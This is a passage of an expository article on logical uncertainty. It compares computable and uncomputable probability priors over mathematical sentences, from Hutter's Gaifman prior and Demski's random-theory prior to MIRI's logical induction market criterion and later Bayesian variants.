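Hutter's second reply was that the prior is "a theoretical gold standard to approximate and aim at", like the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Solomonoff's prior combines the predictions of all computer programs, giving more weight to shorter programs. It is not computable, but an algorithm can approximate it in the limit. Hutter conceded that the Gaifman and Cournot prior is much worse in this respect, since it lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy, but considered it more powerful for induction. He also thought that any approximation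 must preserve the Gaifman condition at least for "hypotheses of practical interest", and knew of no other method that did this correctly.

Philosophers disagree about whether an unattainable standard can guide anyone. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that real agents are not required to meet a standard that no computable agent can meet. Lopez-Wild also discusses the opposing view of Jennifer Carr, who defends ideal standards because allowances for human limits seem to rest on convention. It is hard to explain, for instance, why a poor memory should excuse a mistake when a bias does not.

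Mercier and colleagues are sceptical even of probabilities that an algorithm can approximate in the limit, because nobody knows at any finite stage how close the current value is, or whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that such a probability is as useless for our purposes as one that arithmetic cannot define. If they are right, Hutter's concession makes little practical difference, because a prior that could be approximated in the limit would be no easier to use.

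### Keeping only part of the condition

A compromise would be to require the Gaifman condition only for laws whose instances a computation can check, so that every true Π1 sentence gets probability 1. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that this also causes a problem. Sawin and Demski wrote up the result in July 2013, and MIRI released it in 2014. According to the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report*, a prior that converges to certainty about true Π1 sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must assign arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

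Suppose a coherent, computably approximable probability gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. We can then argue in two steps:

1. Every false Π2 sentence has probability 0. If "for all x there is a y such that R(x,y)" is false, then for some number n there is no such y. "For all y, not R(n,y)" is then a true Π1 sentence, with probability 1. The two sentences exclude each other, so the Π2 sentence has probability 0.
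2. True Π2 sentences cannot all have a probability above some fixed minimum. Suppose they all had at least one in a million. We could then run the approximation and answer "true" whenever the current value is above one in two million, and "false" otherwise. For every Π2 sentence, the answers would eventually settle on the right one. But no algorithm can achieve this. For any proposed algorithm, we can construct a Π2 sentence D that is true exactly when the algorithm answers "false" about D infinitely often. If the answers settle on "true", D is false, and if they settle on "false", D is true.

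A different choice of D gives the stronger conclusion that some true sentence has probability 0. Let D be true exactly when the approximations to D's own probability keep coming arbitrarily close to 0. D is again a Π2 sentence. If D were false, it would have probability 0 by step 1, so its approximations would approach 0 and D would be true. Hence D is true. Its approximations converge, and since they keep coming arbitrarily close to 0, their limit, which is D's probability, is 0.

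No evidence can raise that probability. The prior isn't Cournot either, because D is true of the ordinary numbers, all of which have names.

The theorem makes Hutter's second reply harder to carry out. If an approximable prior satisfies the Gaifman condition for every law with checkable instances, it rules out some truths in advance. Keeping the condition for "hypotheses of practical interest" therefore requires choosing a narrower class of laws. However, sentences like D are contrived, and the theorem does not show that any Π2 sentence of interest to mathematicians gets a low probability.

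### Demski's prior and the 90% problem

Demski had already proposed a prior that does not require certainty about true Π1 sentences. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, a conference paper from 2012, generates theories at random:

1. Draw a random sentence, with shorter sentences more likely.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

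The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A provable sentence never contradicts the others, so it eventually gets in and has probability 1. Any consistent sentence could be drawn first, so its probability is above zero.

Step 2 is not computable, because finding a contradiction can take arbitrarily long. To approximate the probability of a sentence A, Demski's algorithm draws sentences until A or "not A" comes up. It searches for contradictions for a limited time and backtracks whenever it finds one. Each round has a longer time limit than the last, and the share of rounds that end in A converges to A's probability.

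Demski acknowledges that under this prior, the probability of a law does not approach 1 as more of its instances turn out to be true. For example, the process might draw the sentence "0 has G, the successor of anything with G has G, everything with G has F, and something lacks F". This sentence implies F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, but contradicts "for all x, F(x)". Checking instances cannot rule it out, just as observing numbered ravens cannot rule out an unnamed white one.

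The participants in MIRI's December 2013 workshop were more concerned about another fault. Hahn lists four properties that they wanted in a prior:

- It should be computable, and it should allow quick approximate updates.
- As the stock of sentences grows, it should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which they were added.
- Every sentence of length ℓ should have a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, unless logic forces it to be 0.
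- Someone who learns that 90% of a list of sentences are true should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires otherwise.

Hahn thought Demski's prior came closest to being satisfactory among the existing proposals, but Paul Christiano had pointed out that it seems to fail the last requirement. Suppose we learn that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences φ(1), φ(2), … are true. If the random process starts from this information, each time it reaches a new φ(n) it is equally likely to accept φ(n) or its negation. After about 2×10⁹⁹ choices, it will have rejected about half of the sentences it has reached. Only 10⁹⁹ sentences can be false, so the remaining 8×10⁹⁹ must be true.

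If the sentences came up in random order, each would be true with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as the workshop participants wanted. But short sentences tend to come up first. The process almost always reaches φ(1) while both answers are still possible, so φ(1) has a probability of about 0.5. φ(n) also has a probability of about 0.5 if n is enormous but has a short description.

Starting the process from the 90% statement gives nearly the same result here as conditioning on it. Fair coins almost never produce exactly 90% heads in 10¹⁰⁰ tosses, so nearly all of the statement's probability comes from cases where the process draws it early, or draws something that implies it. Some of these cases involve a simple rule, such as "φ(n) is true exactly when n is not divisible by 10", which makes φ(1) true, so the figure of 0.5 is only a rough estimate.

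The workshop did not produce a finished solution. Hahn found it most promising to restate the information so that it concerns a φ(n) picked at random, with shorter sentences more likely to be picked. This would require a language that can refer to the probabilities used for picking. Demski, Benja Fallenstein and a colleague later developed a version of the prior that samples Turing machines (idealised computers) instead of sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents this version and a computable approximation to it.

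## How logical induction differs

By 2016, MIRI's researchers had narrowed the problem of logical uncertainty to two abilities that they could achieve separately but not together. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes both:

- **Respecting logical relations.** "This program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" exclude each other. Their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anyone can run the program.
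- **Learning frequencies.** A claim that nobody can settle yet should get a probability that matches the share of truths among similar claims, much as MIRI's 2013 workshop had asked.

Coherence in the limit ensures neither. A method could give both claims about the program a probability of 1 until the program stops, and still be coherent in the limit. Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues therefore defined a stronger property, inductive coherence, for lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly. If the sentences provably exclude each other, or each provably implies the next, the probabilities must eventually fit this pattern, even while the proofs are still too long to find. According to MIRI's post, the version of Demski's prior that samples Turing machines leads to such a method.

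In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied frequencies using a series of powers of 3 that grow so fast that nobody is likely ever to know their first digits. About 30.1% of all powers of 3 begin with a 1. A method passes the test if its probability for "the nth number in the series begins with a 1" approaches 0.301 as n grows. Their algorithm looks for a simple class of sentences that contains the one in question, checks that no quick program can pick out a part of the class with a different share of true sentences, and uses the share for the whole class as its probability. It isn't designed to obey the laws of probability in the limit, which they call its main drawback.

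### Prices that no trader can exploit

Later that year, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, obtained both abilities from a single condition. They treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 is then a price of 70 cents, at which anyone may buy or sell. The condition involves three things:

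1. A deductive process lists more and more theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. A market is a computable list of prices for all sentences, with new prices each day.
3. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices so far. The time it takes to work out its trades for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

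Traders may hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled. To value these shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these possibilities, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper bound. They call a market a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

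Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the process lists the sentence, and from then on gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose, for example, that the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true.

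Logical induction weakens an older argument for coherence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner with incoherent beliefs would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can also offer such bets, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookmaker, whereas logical induction requires safety only from bookmakers who can compute their bets quickly.

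The amounts that a trader buys and sells must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise some sentences would have no stable price. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. If the amount has to change continuously, there is a price between those at which the trader buys and those at which it sells where it does nothing.

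### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit. A program that fails to produce valid trades within its limit trades nothing. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
2. **Cap their budgets.** For the kth trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
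3. **Combine them.** The algorithm adds up the trades of all the copies, giving each the weight 2^−(k+b). The combination can lose at most $2 in total, because the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b is 2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the combination.
4. **Set the prices.** Imagine a rule that raises the price of whatever the combination wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, within the range from 0 to 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the combination buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combination gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n.

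The combination's gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1. It does not exploit the market, so no single trader does.

### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the other properties share a pattern: if the market lacked the property, some quick trader could exploit it.

Every price converges to a limit, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

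In the limit, a logical inductor's probabilities are coherent, and every theorem has probability 1. Suppose φ and ψ provably exclude each other. If the price of "φ or ψ" stayed below the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, a trader could profit by buying "φ or ψ" and selling the other two.

**Early belief in provable sentences.** Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The axioms prove this for each input separately, because one can run the program, but they don't prove it for all inputs at once. However long the program takes, the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The sum of the prices of the three separate outputs also approaches 1, which satisfies the requirement about logical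 relations.

Logical induction can learn frequencies. Suppose a share p of a quickly computable list of sentences is true, and the axioms settle each one. Suppose also that no quick method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the list with a different share. The price a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. If these prices were repeatedly well below p, a trader could profit on average by buying each time.

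A stronger version of this theorem covers sentences that are true or false together. Take groups of 1, 10, 100, … sentences, where every sentence in a group is the claim that the same distant digit of π is even. A probability of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence, yet by the end of a group at least 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value. The stronger theorem therefore measures frequencies only on sentences spaced far enough apart that each can be settled before the next comes up.

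Logical induction is **non-dogmatic**, meaning that if the axioms do not refute φ, its limiting price is above 0. Otherwise a trader could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The shares would cost at most $1 in total, but their number would grow without limit while φ remained possible. The limiting price is at least C × 2^−κ, where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a constant.

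If the axioms do not refute a sentence, the sentence is true in some model of the axioms. The limiting prices are therefore what Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther call strongly Cournot, given the axioms. Hutter and his co-authors gave up this property to keep the Gaifman condition, which logical induction does not satisfy.

### Three cases

The table compares a prior that is both Gaifman and Cournot, conditioned on Peano's axioms, with a logical inductor whose deductive process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

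| Case | Gaifman and Cournot prior | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| A far digit of π, before anyone computes it | 1 for the true digit, 0 for the others | About 0.1 for each digit |
| "Peano arithmetic is consistent" | 1 | Strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit |
| "All ravens are black", as every numbered raven turns out black | Approaches 1 | Approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1 |

The 2013 prior is logically omniscient, so it is certain of any given digit of π from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues consider how a logical inductor treats sentences such as "digit number A(n) of π is 7", where A is an extremely fast-growing function. These sentences are short but take far too long to check. If no quick method can predict the digits, the probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1. A sentence's probability moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process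 reaches its digit.

This result assumes that the digits are that hard to predict. Yuan pointed out in 2016 that nobody had proved that π is normal, a property that would imply each digit appears a tenth of the time. The two theories also disagree only temporarily here, because on any sentence that the axioms prove or refute, the inductor's price approaches the value that the prior gave from the start.

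"No proof from Peano's axioms ends in a contradiction" is a Π1 sentence. If it is true, a Gaifman prior gives it probability 1. Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove it, and they do not refute it, so non-dogmatism keeps the inductor's limiting price for it strictly between 0 and 1.

The inductor leaves some probability on a contradiction only for "proofs" whose length is a nonstandard number, one larger than every ordinary natural number. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "no proof with at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches 1. For any quickly computable list of inconsistent theories, the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1, so it does not simply trust every theory.

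Even so, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the general sentence need not end up particularly high, which is a weak result for a sentence that most users of arithmetic take for granted. Those users can add it as an axiom, since conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with its axioms gives a logical inductor for the larger set of axioms.

Suppose the deductive process also lists "raven 0 is black", "raven 1 is black" and so on. A program can write out these sentences quickly, so the probability on day n of "raven n is black" approaches 1, even if the process lists that sentence much later. But the list does not rule out an unnamed raven of another colour. The probability of "some raven is not black" therefore stays above 0, and the law that all ravens are black never becomes certain, as in the earlier example where its probability stopped at 0.5.

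### Why the 2016 paper accepts this

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted. One is "Gaifman inductivity", which requires belief in a Π1 sentence to approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its examples. They name Hutter and his co-authors as advocates of this property. They call the 2013 prior "quite desirable" but object that no algorithm can approximate it.

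*Logical Induction* also states that no method can combine Gaifman inductivity with computable approximation and coherence in the limit. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that weakening coherence does not help if the reasoner is non-dogmatic. *Logical Induction* therefore gives up Gaifman inductivity. Its algorithm is designed only to be computable and to resist exploitation by efficiently computable traders, and ten more of the seventeen properties follow from these two.

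The inductor's limiting prices are still uncomputable, as are the coherent probabilities without the Gaifman condition that Mercier and colleagues studied. An algorithm can compute each day's prices only because they are not fully coherent on any day.

### How long good behaviour can take

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it runs a growing number of programs and then searches by brute force for suitable prices. It must check each candidate against every combination of truth values for the sentences the traders mention, and each additional sentence doubles the number of combinations.

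A faster algorithm would still face a limit that applies to every logical inductor. Suppose we could compute, for any provable sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin and a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is still further than that margin from 1.

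If φ is provable, only the search for a proof succeeds. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below 1, so the search for a low price succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide provability in Peano arithmetic. No algorithm can do that, so no computable bound of this kind exists.

The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the market would still be a logical inductor. So the theorem about π does not guarantee a price near 10 cents for any digit we might choose today. Hutter's confirmation theorem has a similar weakness, since it gives no rate of convergence either.

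No one can direct the algorithm towards a particular question, either. In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield argued that mathematicians judge conjectures largely by analogy, and doubted that the theory captures this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the prices will reflect any analogy that a quick program can write out as two lists of sentences whose truth values usually match. Mike Shulman, another participant, was not sure that many real analogies take this form.

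### A return to Bayesian priors

A logical inductor sets new prices each day instead of conditioning a fixed prior on each new theorem. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a 2018 post, explains that if a computable prior conditions on theorems as they arrive, someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push its probabilities up and down as often as they like without saying anything false. For example, a proof of "if φ, then B" rules out the cases in which φ is true and B is false, which can only lower the probability of φ. The 2013 prior avoids this problem because it already assigns probability 1 to every theorem.

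*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat. The solution draws sentences at random, as Demski's prior does, but discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. An algorithm can check for such contradictions, so it can compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy.

Eisenstat also treats the order of the draws as the order in which the world reveals sentences. If φ is the fifth theorem proved, the prior is conditioned on "the fifth sentence drawn is φ", which is more specific than φ itself. Let m(φ) be the chance of drawing φ in a single draw. As long as φ is undecided, it could be drawn next, so its probability is at least m(φ). By the same reasoning, its probability is at most 1 − m(not φ). These bounds hold whichever theorems are proved first.

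The probabilities also converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences are eventually revealed, not on the order. Participants in MIRI's 2013 workshop had asked for this independence from order, which the logical induction criterion does not guarantee. In the raven case, however, Eisenstat's prior gives the same kind of answer as a logical inductor. The probability of "Some raven is not black" never falls below the chance that this sentence is drawn next, so "All ravens are black" never becomes certain.

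In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Alex Appel objected that Eisenstat's prior is still partly omniscient, because it immediately assigns probability 1 to everything that follows by "and", "or" and "not", even when working it out would take enormous time. Appel proposed drawing programs that accept or reject lists of sentences, dropping those that reject sentences already revealed, and letting the rest influence the next draw. Most of the expected benefits were conjectures, and Appel later found a gap in the argument for coherence in the limit. Neither post proves anything like the theorem that each possible value of a far digit of π gets a probability of about 10%.

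Later work has also tried to get such estimates without relying on past successes. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) builds on the idea of treating two quantities as independent until an argument shows a connection. It aims to estimate a quantity from arguments about that quantity, whereas a logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. Logical induction is still used as a reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one way to supply the degree of belief needed by programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other, when that search runs out of time.
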